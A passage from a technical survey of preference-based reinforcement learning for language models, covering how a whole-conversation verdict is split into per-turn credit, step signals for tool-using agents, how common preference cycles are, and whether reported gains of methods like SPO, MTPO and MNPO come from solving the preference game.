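The answer comes at the end, so these runs used only the verdict on the finished solution and don't test the summed payoff. In a check with turn-level verdicts, MPO scored the same on GSM8K and 57.2 instead of 57.3 on MATH.

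The practical advantage of MPO and OMPO over the original Step-DPO is that their supervision is easier to obtain. Step-DPO needs the correct answers during training and a model strong enough to find the first wrong step, whereas MPO and OMPO need only a model that can pick the better of two solutions. With the same Llama 3 preference model, MPO beat Step-DPO by 1.7 points on MATH and scored almost the same on GSM8K. OMPO and MPO differ on GSM8K by about six of the 1,319 test problems.

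## Dividing one verdict among many actions

A verdict on two finished conversations is a single number, but training has to adjust every reply. Labels at every turn avoid this problem by changing the preference game, as the previous section explained. An algorithm that keeps the whole-conversation verdict needs a rule for how much credit each reply gets. The rule may be wrong on average (bias), be right on average but noisy (variance), or require a lot of computation, and each method below has at least one of these faults.

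### Splitting the verdict equally

The practical version of SPO pays every step the same share. Swamy and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged. Let $r(\xi)$ be the reward of a trajectory with $H$ steps, and pay $r(\xi)/H$ at each step. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{r(\xi)}{H}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\big[r(\xi)\big].$$

Each policy's expected total is the same before and after the split, so the same policies come out on top.

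This lemma is about total reward, but most learning algorithms credit an action only with the reward from that step onwards. This is normally harmless, because an action can't change rewards the agent has already received. But when a verdict is split equally across a ten-step episode, the tenth action helps decide the verdict and so affects the shares assigned to the first nine steps. The algorithm ignores those shares, so it credits the tenth action with a tenth of the verdict and the first action with all of it. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each history, late actions are still updated in the right direction, but more slowly. A neural network shares its weights across steps, so early actions have more influence when their updates conflict with those for late actions.

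Assigning the whole verdict to the final step would avoid this, but it works badly in long control tasks because many algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.00004 of its full value. Swamy and colleagues report that the equal split made policy search significantly faster in practice.

The proof also requires every trajectory to have exactly $H$ steps. Suppose lengths vary and a developer divides each score by a fixed maximum length of ten. A trajectory with a score of 0.4 then receives 0.04 per step, which totals 0.2 if it ends after five steps and 0.4 if it lasts for ten. This rewards the policy for prolonging conversations that it is winning. A ten-step conversation that scores 0.4 even receives a higher total than a five-step one that scores 0.6, which receives only 0.3.

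For losing conversations, the incentive depends on the scale. On SPO's scale from −1 to 1, a score of −0.4 gives a total reward of −0.2 over five steps and −0.4 over ten, which favors losing quickly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same conversation has a win rate of 0.3 and gives a total reward of 0.15 or 0.3, which favors prolonging it. Dividing by the actual length removes both incentives. Episodes in the control suite normally have a fixed length, but SPO's pseudocode for tasks with prompts also divides by $H$, and conversations vary in length.

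### Value networks without memory

Dividing the verdict equally among a trajectory's actions makes each action's credit noisy, because a useless action in a winning trajectory gets as much credit as the decisive one. A *value network* can reduce this noise by predicting the remaining reward from each state, so that an action gets credit only for doing better than predicted. Swamy and colleagues warn that a network given only the current state may learn poor values when the reward depends on the whole trajectory.

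The agent that plays rock, paper, scissors twice shows what goes wrong. Suppose it plays rock 80% of the time at the second step and paper and scissors 10% each, and that any matched pair beats the current opponent 80% of the time and any unmatched pair 30%. An opening rock then leads to a win with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.70$, and an opening paper with probability 0.35.

A value network whose only input is the step number must give both situations the same value at the second step. If the whole verdict arrives at the end, and the algorithm scores the first action by the network's value for the next state, rock and paper get the same score as first actions. Splitting the verdict equally between the steps recovers half of the difference between rock and paper, because half of the verdict arrives with the first action. A network that takes the history as input can recover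 all of it. An algorithm can also use the actual verdict instead of the network's later predictions, which removes this bias but brings back the noise.

### A value for every turn

In dialogue the state is usually the full transcript, so the value network's input includes all the earlier turns. Shani and colleagues train such a network for the neural version of MTPO. It uses the transcript so far to predict the preference-based Q-function's target, which is the chance of beating the policy's own conversations minus the penalties still to come. The network gives one value per turn, whereas many language-model methods give one per token. All the words in a reply therefore get the same credit, even if the reply contains both a useful question and a rude remark.

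MTPO turns these values into credit with *generalised advantage estimation*. Leaving out the penalty and any discounting, let $V(s_h)$ be the predicted win rate before turn $h$, and put the actual verdict in place of $V(s_{H+1})$. The prediction changes over the turn by

$$\delta_h = V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h),$$

and the reply's credit is a weighted sum of this change and all later ones:

$$\hat A_h = \delta_h + \lambda\,\delta_{h+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{h+2} + \dots$$

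For example, suppose the predicted win rates before each of the three turns of a conversation are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60, and the preference model then gives the finished conversation a 0.90 chance of beating its rival.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in predicted win rate | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Credit with $\lambda = 0$ | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Credit with $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
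| Credit with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change counts. This gives little noise, but any error in the network's predictions directly affects the credit. With $\lambda = 1$, each reply gets the final verdict minus the prediction before that reply. The errors of later predictions then cancel, but each reply's credit also depends on chance in everything that follows.

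Shani and colleagues use 0.95, which is close to the second extreme. The reply at turn 2 gets positive credit even though the predicted win rate fell after it. In a ten-turn conversation, the first reply still gets 63% of the change at the last turn, since $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$.

The value network is a second model that must be trained. MTPO's settings also delay the policy's training by 1,000 steps, presumably so that the value network can learn something useful first.

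### When the target moves

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an unfinished conversation changes during training because the policy gets better at finishing it. In the preference game, even a finished transcript changes in value, because the opponent is the policy itself, which changes during training.

In the earlier three-option cycle, transcript B wins 43% of its comparisons with a policy that produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. If training shifts the policy to 60% C and 20% each for A and B, B's win rate rises to 57%. A value network that has learned the old figure then discourages B when it should encourage it. The network has to relearn such values as the policy changes, so a policy that changes too quickly will train on outdated ones. Updating the opponent less often would give the network time to catch up, but the policy would then spend longer adapting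 to an old version of itself.

Stored rewards go out of date in the same way. In SPO's control experiments, the reward-model baseline rescored old trajectories with its current reward model, which Swamy and colleagues found worked better than keeping the old scores. SPO's pseudocode calculates a trajectory's win rate only once, just after the episode. Updating it later would require new comparisons with recent trajectories.

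### Continuing from the same turn

An algorithm can do without a value network by *branching*, which means continuing a conversation from two different replies at the same turn and comparing the endings. As with REFUEL, this comparison is unbiased if the current policy generates the continuations.

Comparing replies by the average verdict on their continuations has high variance, because each continuation includes the luck of all later turns. If about half of the continuations win, the difference between two averages of $K$ verdicts each has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/K}$. Reducing this to 0.05 takes 200 continuations per reply, or somewhat fewer if the preference model returns probabilities instead of single verdicts.

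Branching at every turn of a ten-turn conversation, with two replies at each turn and four continuations of each reply, requires generating 440 turns, as many as in 44 complete conversations. REFUEL generates fewer by branching at one random turn per conversation. Branching also requires returning to an earlier point in the conversation, which is easy with a simulated user but not with a real one.

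The result also depends on the opponent. In the played-out baseline for Education Dialogue, the judge compares the two endings with each other. This can reverse the order of two replies, as the MTPO example showed. Estimating MTPO's Q-values requires comparing each ending with fresh conversations that start from the first turn. Using the same fresh conversations for both branches removes some of the noise.

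*T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods for training agents. ARPO branches where the model's uncertainty (its entropy) suggests that another attempt would be informative. GiGPO finds states that recur in different trajectories, such as the same page of a shopping site, and compares the actions taken there, without generating extra branches. This suits websites and text games better than conversations, where the full transcript almost never recurs after the first turn.

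Kim, In and colleagues (2026) also object in *PAIR* that methods based on complete rollouts are wasteful, because they must finish every trajectory before producing any signal, even when an early step was clearly wrong.

### Win rates within a group

SPO's version for dialogue rewards each trajectory by its average score against the others from the same prompt. Because the others are independent samples from the current policy, this average is an unbiased estimate of the trajectory's score against that policy, and it never goes out of date. Larger groups make the estimate more precise, but the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group's size, from 28 for eight trajectories to 120 for sixteen. The queue in SPO's control experiments needs fewer comparisons. In the test where the rater always picks the higher true reward, SPO used about 1 million comparisons, while the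 reward-model baseline used 2.5 million.

A group win rate sets the reward for a whole trajectory but doesn't split it among the actions. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, subtracts the group's average reward from each trajectory's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and assigns the result to every action in the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues point out that an above-average outcome then reinforces a redundant search as much as the successful purchase that follows it.

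Sometimes a group gives no signal. Suppose it contains three conversations, A, B and C, and the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each wins one comparison and loses one, so all three have a win rate of one half, or zero on SPO's scale. Subtracting the average then leaves every action with zero credit.

This is the right answer if the policy produces A, B and C equally often and nothing else beats them, because the policy is then already a minimax winner and needs no change. If the policy produces A 60% of the time, it should shift towards C, but this group gives no signal to do so. Other groups do, such as one with two copies of A and one of C, where C wins both comparisons. The signal is correct when averaged over many groups, so the group with no signal adds variance but no bias.

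The zero is misleading when all three conversations share a fault. Suppose each gives the user a wrong dose of a medicine, and a fourth conversation, D, would give the right dose and always beat them. The policy is then as exploitable as it could be, but the win rates within the group are the same as at an equilibrium. A score for each conversation could at least alert the developer, because the group's average score would be low, whereas its average win rate is always one half.

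The fault stays hidden until the policy produces a conversation that avoids it. In a group of A, B, C and D, D wins all three of its comparisons and the others win one of three each, which is a strong signal. If the policy produces D once in a hundred conversations, about 3% of groups of three and 15% of groups of sixteen contain it. If the policy never produces D, larger groups don't help. The developer could add conversations from another model to the groups, which would reveal the fault, but the policy would then have to learn from text it didn't generate.

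Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, three conversations with win rates of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 get exactly the same credit as three with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Near a minimax winner that mixes several kinds of conversation, the true win rates of those kinds are all close to one half, so most of the differences within a group are noise. The division amplifies that noise when the policy should stop changing much.

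### Step signals for agents

Researchers working on agents that use tools or browse websites also have to divide credit among many actions, but usually for a simpler outcome, such as whether the agent completed the task. ArCHer and Turn-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues discuss as earlier work, train turn-level value networks much like MTPO's. Two methods from 2026 get a signal for each step without training another large model.

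T2SPO measures progress by the number of turns left until success. If a past trajectory succeeded after 12 turns, the state after 4 turns gets the label 8. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, takes 256 such examples as input and predicts the number of turns left for each state of a new trajectory. Its weights never change, and examples from new successes replace old ones in its input.

Each step earns credit equal to the drop in predicted distance. An action that cuts the distance from six turns to four earns 2, and a redundant search that leaves it at six earns nothing. T2SPO rescales these credits, limits extreme values, and adds them with a weight of 0.10 to the credit that GRPO gives the whole trajectory. A group can therefore still provide a training signal when every attempt fails.

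Zhang and colleagues tested T2SPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with a value network | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
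| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| T2SPO | 74.7 | 83.6 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

T2SPO did best on WebShop, but GiGPO stayed well ahead on ALFWorld. With the smaller model, T2SPO beat GRPO by 1.9 points on ALFWorld, but this means little because T2SPO's runs had a standard deviation of 10 points. Zhang and colleagues also took the other methods' results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them. T2SPO started with an archive of 128 trajectories from a separately trained policy, which gave it experience that the baselines may not have had.

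The distance estimates were fairly accurate. On successful WebShop trajectories, they were off by 0.82 turns on average, compared with 1.00 for the best simple method that averaged the labels of similar states. Estimating the distances took about 21% of training time. Failures are harder to use because they have no distance to success. When Zhang and colleagues labelled failed states with the maximum episode length and let them make up as much as a quarter of the examples, the larger model's success rate on ALFWorld rose to 89.3%, but the smaller model's success rate on WebShop fell from 73.7% to 68.2%.

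PAIR scores each step using the agent's internal state. Kim and colleagues train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from the model's activations whether a step is correct. They found that such probes fail after an earlier mistake. The activations reflect whether a step fits the preceding text, so the probe scores a step that continues the error above one that repairs it. Statistics about the model's attention, meaning which earlier parts of the text it draws on, were more reliable after a mistake but less accurate when the earlier steps were correct. PAIR therefore feeds the probe's score and the attention statistics into a second small classifier, which learns when to correct the score.

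Kim and colleagues used this signal to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two sets of tool-use tasks. The figures are again success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the step signal | GTA | ToolBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (final outcome only) | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Probe of the last token's activations | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| Tree-GRPO, which uses branching | 19.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o mini scoring every step | 23.9 | 42.0 |
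| PAIR's score used directly | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| PAIR's score compared with the trajectory's running average | 24.9 | 45.0 |

The lead over GPT-4o mini on GTA is one point, with standard deviations of about four points for both methods. On ToolBench it is three points, slightly more than one standard deviation. When PAIR's score was used directly, it did a little worse than GPT-4o mini on both benchmarks, so the advantage depends on comparing each step with the running average. PAIR takes much less computation, though, since it reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

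PAIR trains its classifiers once on labelled steps, before training the policy. The policy's activations change during training, and the reward favours changes that raise the classifiers' score. Success rates show that this did not ruin the signal in these experiments, but longer training could make a high score a less reliable sign of a correct step.

### From task success to win rates

Within one round of the preference game, the opponent is fixed, so each trajectory's win rate is an ordinary expected reward. Equal splitting, turn-level values, branching and group averages therefore work within a round. In tasks where states recur, GiGPO could also use win rates, comparing actions by how often their trajectories beat complete trajectories from the same prompt. Information from earlier rounds doesn't carry over as easily.

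T2SPO relies on such information. If an agent bought the right item last week, its trajectory is still a success today, but in the preference game, a conversation that beat last week's policy may lose to today's. "Turns until success" is also a poor measure of progress in a conversation, because a longer conversation may be better. A developer could replace the distance labels with win rates, and TabPFN would suit this well because new labels change its predictions without retraining. But the labels would have to be refreshed constantly. If the stored examples came from 64 conversations, comparing each with four fresh ones from the same prompt would require 256 new conversations per update, twice as many as T2SPO normally generates.

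When the outcome is success or failure, a group in which every attempt succeeds gives no training signal. A judge that ranks conversations consistently and without ties always gives one, because it places some conversations above others. This lets a policy keep improving after it has mastered a task, but the policy may also optimize for trivial differences in style.

PAIR's score doesn't depend on an opponent, which is reasonable for questions such as whether a tool call was correct. But adding the score to a win rate changes the game, sometimes in unexpected ways. In the three-option cycle, suppose transcript A gets a bonus that raises its win rate against B and C by 0.1. The minimax winner still produces A a third of the time, but now produces C 53% of the time and B only 13%. C gains because it still beats A, while B now loses to A more often. If the bonus is larger than 1/6, A beats both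 B and C, and the minimax winner always produces A.

One kind of step credit leaves the solution unchanged. It adds $\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi(s)$ is any estimate of how promising state $s$ is, set to zero at the end of every trajectory. Summed over a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $-\Phi(s_1)$, which is the same for every trajectory from a given prompt. The added credit therefore shifts all payoffs against a given opponent equally, so the best reply to that opponent stays the same. This holds even if the developer changes $\Phi$ in every round to follow the opponent, so a predicted win rate against the current policy would be a natural choice for $\Phi$.

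T2SPO starts from this formula but loses the guarantee because it rescales the differences, leaves some out and treats failed endings separately, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The GRPO version also adds each difference directly to the credit for a single step, without the later differences that would cancel it. An action that appears to bring the agent closer to its goal can therefore keep its bonus even if it leads to a dead end.

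## Whether the reported gains come from solving the game

A policy trained on comparisons can beat one trained on a reward even if it is far from a minimax winner. Solving the game explains such a gain only if the minimax winner differs from the policy that maximises a fitted reward. This usually requires preference cycles among the best conversations, although randomness in the environment can also make the two policies differ. Training must also bring the policy close enough to the minimax winner for the difference to matter.

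### How common cycles are

The best measurements come from model judges comparing single responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of answers from three models to instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the results. On 4 to 8% of instructions, the verdicts did not fit any ranking of the three answers. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21 to 23% whichever models were compared.

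A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to that rate. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases, such as a preference for answers in one position in the prompt.

These rates also don't measure how strong the cycles are. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 51 to 49 each time, a policy that always picks A has an exploitability of only 0.01, so the minimax winner would improve on it very little. Cycles were most common among similar models, where margins are probably small, so even 8% may overstate how often solving the game would help. But a policy chooses among far more than three responses, which makes it more likely that some of them form a cycle.

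It is also unclear whether a developer should preserve a judge's cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as inconsistencies and uses tournament graphs to remove them from judges' training data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's own choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, which is Condorcet's paradox within one model. The minimax winner depends only on the averaged preferences, so it is the same whether the cycles come from errors or from a mixture of rankings. If they are errors, solving the game more accurately builds them into the policy.

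There is less evidence about people. Swamy and colleagues cite May (1954) and Tversky (1969) on human choice, and Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), but none of this work concerns conversations with a language model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) shows how cycles could arise but not how often they do, because it built its cyclic dataset by changing the criterion between comparisons. For instance, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty.

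No one appears to have published a cycle rate for people comparing model responses, or for any kind of rater comparing multi-turn conversations. Measuring one would take many votes, because if three conversations are exactly tied, independent majority votes on the three pairs produce a false cycle a quarter of the time. Telling a 55% majority from a tie takes about 270 votes per pair, or roughly 800 for one trio of conversations.

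### Tournaments between agent runs

Researchers who train agents have adopted pairwise comparison for a reason unrelated to cycles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, train agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. They found that as an agent improves, a judge that scores each run separately gives scores in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In their example, repeated scores of the same run varied about as much as scores of different runs. GRPO then divides by this small spread, which amplifies the noise.

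Their judge instead reads two runs side by side, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scores both. Judging every pair among 16 runs would take 120 comparisons, so they generate one run by always choosing the most likely next token, compare the other 15 with it, and use the results to seed a knockout tournament. This takes 30 comparisons in total. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that the resulting training signal is nearly as accurate as the one from all 120, and that their agents substantially outperform agents trained with GRPO.

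*ArenaFlow* (2026), which builds on this method, converts a run's rank into the reward

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and the best run has rank 0. If the judge's preferences follow a strict order, a run with rank $k$ loses to exactly $k$ others, so this reward equals its win rate within the group. That is the same reward as in SPO's version for dialogue, apart from the scale. The improvement over separate scores can therefore come from a judge that sees small differences more clearly when it reads two runs together.

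The two rewards differ when there is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each run wins one of its two comparisons, but a knockout still has one winner. C wins if A and B meet first, and A wins if B and C meet first. The close agreement between the knockout and the full set of comparisons suggests that strong cycles were uncommon, although counting them directly would be better evidence.

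*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new solution with only the best, worst and median of those already finished. This takes fewer comparisons than a full round-robin and avoids its delays, which would make the training signal staler. But those three opponents are not a random sample of the policy's output, so if preferences are cyclic, a win rate against them can differ from the win rate the game requires.

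*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a useful control for long-form writing, a baseline that rewards each answer by its win rate against all the other answers to the same query. Comparing this baseline with GRPO on separately scored answers isolates the benefit of relative judgements, and that benefit doesn't require preference cycles either.

### Eight policies in a strict order

If cycles explained MTPO's success in Education Dialogue, the teaching task described earlier, one might expect to find some among the trained policies. Shani and colleagues compared eight policies in all 28 pairings, and the results form a strict order:

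1. MTPO-τ
2. MTPO
3. Multi-turn RLHF
4. Single-turn RLHF with predicted labels
5. Single-turn RLHF with played-out labels
6. Nash-MD with predicted labels
7. Nash-MD with played-out labels
8. The starting model

The policies form a strict order, in which each one beats every policy below it. If all 28 results were coin tosses, such an order would appear about once in 6,700 attempts. Two pairs are nearly tied, at 0.515 and 0.510, but the policies in each pair are adjacent in the order, so reversing either result would only swap their places. If the results miss a cycle, the most likely reason is an error in multi-turn RLHF's win rate of 0.55 against Nash-MD with played-out labels, which has a standard deviation of 0.073 across runs.

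The win rates do not fit a single Bradley-Terry score, however. Multi-turn RLHF beat the starting model 78.8% of the time, and single-turn RLHF with predicted labels beat it 83.6% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that multi-turn RLHF would beat the single-turn version about 42% of the time, but multi-turn RLHF won 60%. The judge's preferences need not be cyclic, because averaging over conversations of varying quality can produce this kind of mismatch even when the judge follows the formula exactly.

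The strict order also doesn't rule out cycles among individual conversations. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while a faulty conversation D loses to all three. Policies X, Y and Z produce D 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and otherwise choose equally among A, B and C. X then beats Y 55% of the time, Y beats Z 55% of the time, and X beats Z 60% of the time. The policies rank strictly by how rarely they produce D, and the cycle among A, B and C averages out. Cycles that run in different directions for different prompts can also cancel out.

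Xu and colleagues observed this pattern in real comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on some instructions, but its average win rates for 20 models contained no cycle in any of the 1,140 trios. A few cycles appeared when they called the judge only once per comparison and put the answers in random order.

Shani and colleagues say that MTPO's lead over multi-turn RLHF is expected because the environment is not based on a reward. But preferences can fit a reward even if nobody used one to create them. A more direct test would be to sample several lessons on the same topic, compare every pair, and check whether MTPO's lead is concentrated on topics with strong preference cycles.

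Cyclic preferences cannot explain MTPO's lead over RLHF in Car Dealer, because every preference there was computed from sale prices with a Bradley-Terry formula. Shani and colleagues suggest that MTPO leads there because the preference model generalises better. That explanation concerns the accuracy of the training signal, and it could apply to Education Dialogue too.

### Fresh comparisons as a rival explanation

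The gains may also come from self-play giving the policy feedback on its current output. A reward model trained once, on an early policy's output, may become unreliable as the policy changes. Updating it on newer output might then provide most of the benefit without an explicit game.

Swamy and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, remarking that a reward-based method resembles SPO if it updates its reward model often enough. The condition for the best Bradley-Terry fit shows why. Suppose both outputs in every training pair come from the current policy $\pi_t$, and the reward model is flexible enough to fit the data as well as possible. The fitted reward then satisfies

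$$\sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = P(y \succ \pi_t)$$

for every output $y$. The left side increases with $r(y)$, and in every other respect it is the same for all outputs. So the output with the higher win rate against the current policy always gets the higher reward, even if the preferences are cyclic.

In the earlier three-option cycle, where the policy chooses A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the fitted rewards are about 0 for A, −0.27 for B and 0.27 for C. These are roughly twice SPO's rewards, so halving the step size used with them would make the two updates almost the same. Constantly refreshing the reward model is therefore another way of playing the game. The important question is whether its advantage over a frozen reward model comes from handling cycles or simply from more accurate rewards for current outputs.

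When Swamy and colleagues stopped updating the reward model partway through training their simulated robots, performance consistently fell. Fresh data therefore matters even if a reward explains every preference. REFUEL's results for dialogue also suggest this, since it used a fixed reward model but generated new conversations with the current policy in every round.

The first of several replies comes from the control tasks, where SPO was compared with a reward model that kept learning throughout. SPO still learned faster on some tasks, and it consistently passed the threshold in the task with a limit on late reward, which the reward model often had difficulty doing. Neither a stale reward model nor cycles can explain these results.

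Refreshing a reward model is also harder in practice than in the formula. In the three-option test with cyclic preferences, Swamy and colleagues updated the reward model every 16 policy updates and gave the policy a stronger incentive to stay random than SPO had. The policy's average choice over training still ended up near a single option, so it mostly got stuck instead of cycling through the options. Less frequent updates made it settle even earlier on an arbitrary option, while more frequent ones made training unstable. SPO did have an advantage in this test, but a more stable way of refreshing the reward model might remove it.

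Fresh comparisons also explain MTPO's gains less well than SPO's. SPO's simulated rater always applies the true preference function to new trajectories. MTPO also compares new conversations with those of an up-to-date opponent, but it uses a preference model trained in advance on old conversations. This model can make errors on unfamiliar conversations, just as a reward model can.

A developer could separate the explanations by training policies with reward models and with preference models, keeping one model of each type frozen and updating another on the same number of new labels. Running all four versions on preferences with and without cycles would show how much of any gain depends on cycles. Neither the MTPO nor the SPO paper includes this full comparison.

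### How close the policies are to equilibrium

Even if preferences are cyclic, the game explains a policy's success only if the policy is near an equilibrium. The gridworlds used to test MPO and OMPO were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. For dialogue, published win rates give only lower bounds on it. In Shani and colleagues' table, the win rate of each policy's best rival implies an exploitability of at least 0.41 for the starting model, 0.09 for multi-turn RLHF and 0.06 for MTPO. No policy in the table beats MTPO-τ, but none of the other seven was trained to beat it.

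If MTPO and MTPO-τ used the same penalty weight, they would converge to the same equilibrium, and each would be expected to win half of their comparisons. MTPO-τ won 56%. At least one of them may not have converged, but the two runs used different penalty weights, so the difference does not prove this.

A better estimate requires an opponent trained specifically to beat the policy under test. The procedure could work as follows:

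1. Freeze the policy and generate several conversations from each training prompt.
2. Train an opponent on the same prompts by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its reward is the win rate of its conversations against the frozen policy's.
3. Repeat with several random seeds, starting models and learning rates, and use validation prompts to choose the strongest opponent.
4. Measure that opponent's win rate on new prompts, with fresh conversations from both sides.

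The final win rate minus 1/2 is a lower bound on exploitability, up to sampling error. With 1,600 independent comparisons, the standard error is at most 0.0125, so an opponent that wins 55% of the time would be clear evidence of a weakness. Failure to find a winning opponent would be weaker evidence that the policy has no weakness, because the opponent's training might have failed. A developer could test the training procedure by running it against a policy with a known weakness, such as the starting model.

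The opponent might also win by producing strange text that exploits the judge. That would still count as exploitability under the judge's preferences, but a second judge or human raters could check whether the win is genuine. Reporting the opponent's win rate at several limits on its KL divergence from the reference policy would also help. If the opponent wins only after moving very far from ordinary dialogue, the policy may be robust enough in practice. When testing convergence in the penalised game, the training penalty should also apply to the opponent, because the penalised equilibrium can lose to an opponent without the penalty.

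Another reason for doubt is that the theorems often cover a different policy from the one the experiments keep.

| Method | Policy in the theorem | Policy in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPO | Average over all rounds | The saved policy that did best on validation data |
| MTPO | Last policy, with exact Q-values | A neural policy after 50,000 steps, without the term that keeps it near the previous policy |
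| OMPO | Average over all rounds | The best-scoring policy from three approximate rounds |

If one policy clearly beats all the others, these substitutions may do little harm, because both the average and the last policy tend towards it. They matter most when the solution has to randomise, which is also when the game has the largest advantage over a reward. Swamy and colleagues leave for future work the question of the last policy's convergence when the learner sees only sampled comparisons.

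### More than one opponent

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that the two-player game is itself too narrow. They say that training against one opponent creates a "single-opponent bias" and misses the variety of real preferences. Their method, MNPO, is for single responses. It has $n$ players, each of which tries to do well against all the others while staying near a reference policy. The basic update for player $i$ is

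$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \propto \Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P\big(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

It starts from a geometric average of the other players' policies and favours responses with a high average win rate against them.

The criticism doesn't apply to the solution of the two-player game. A minimax winner wins at least half the time against every policy, so its average against any group of opponents is also at least half. If all the players start with the same policy, the formula reduces to ordinary self-play, because the product equals the current policy and the sum equals its usual win rate. The players therefore remain identical in every round.

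In practice, MNPO uses earlier versions of the policy as the additional opponents. This could make training smoother, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. In the three-option cycle with $\eta = 1$ and no pull towards a reference, suppose the opponents are the current and previous policies, weighted equally. Near the even mixture, the policy's distance from it still grows by about 0.3% per round, compared with 0.5% for ordinary self-play. OMPO's forecast makes the distance shrink because it uses the previous opponent to predict the next one instead of averaging over past ones.

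Wu, Huang and colleagues tested MNPO by training Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in per cent, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
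| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

MNPO did best on all three benchmarks, but only its lead on Arena-Hard is large, and the table does not show how much scores vary between runs. INPO, the strongest baseline, is a three-player method in the paper's classification, with the current policy and the reference as opponents, so comparing it with MNPO does not test one opponent against several.

MNPO's training preferences came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each response. These scores rank the responses to each prompt in a single order, so MNPO's gains cannot come from learning cyclic preferences. The experiment also used one reward model instead of varied annotators. Wu, Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better handling of diverse and non-transitive preferences, but smoother updates or better-tuned settings would explain the results at least as well. They also define a duality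 gap for the multiplayer game but do not report a measurement of it in their main results.
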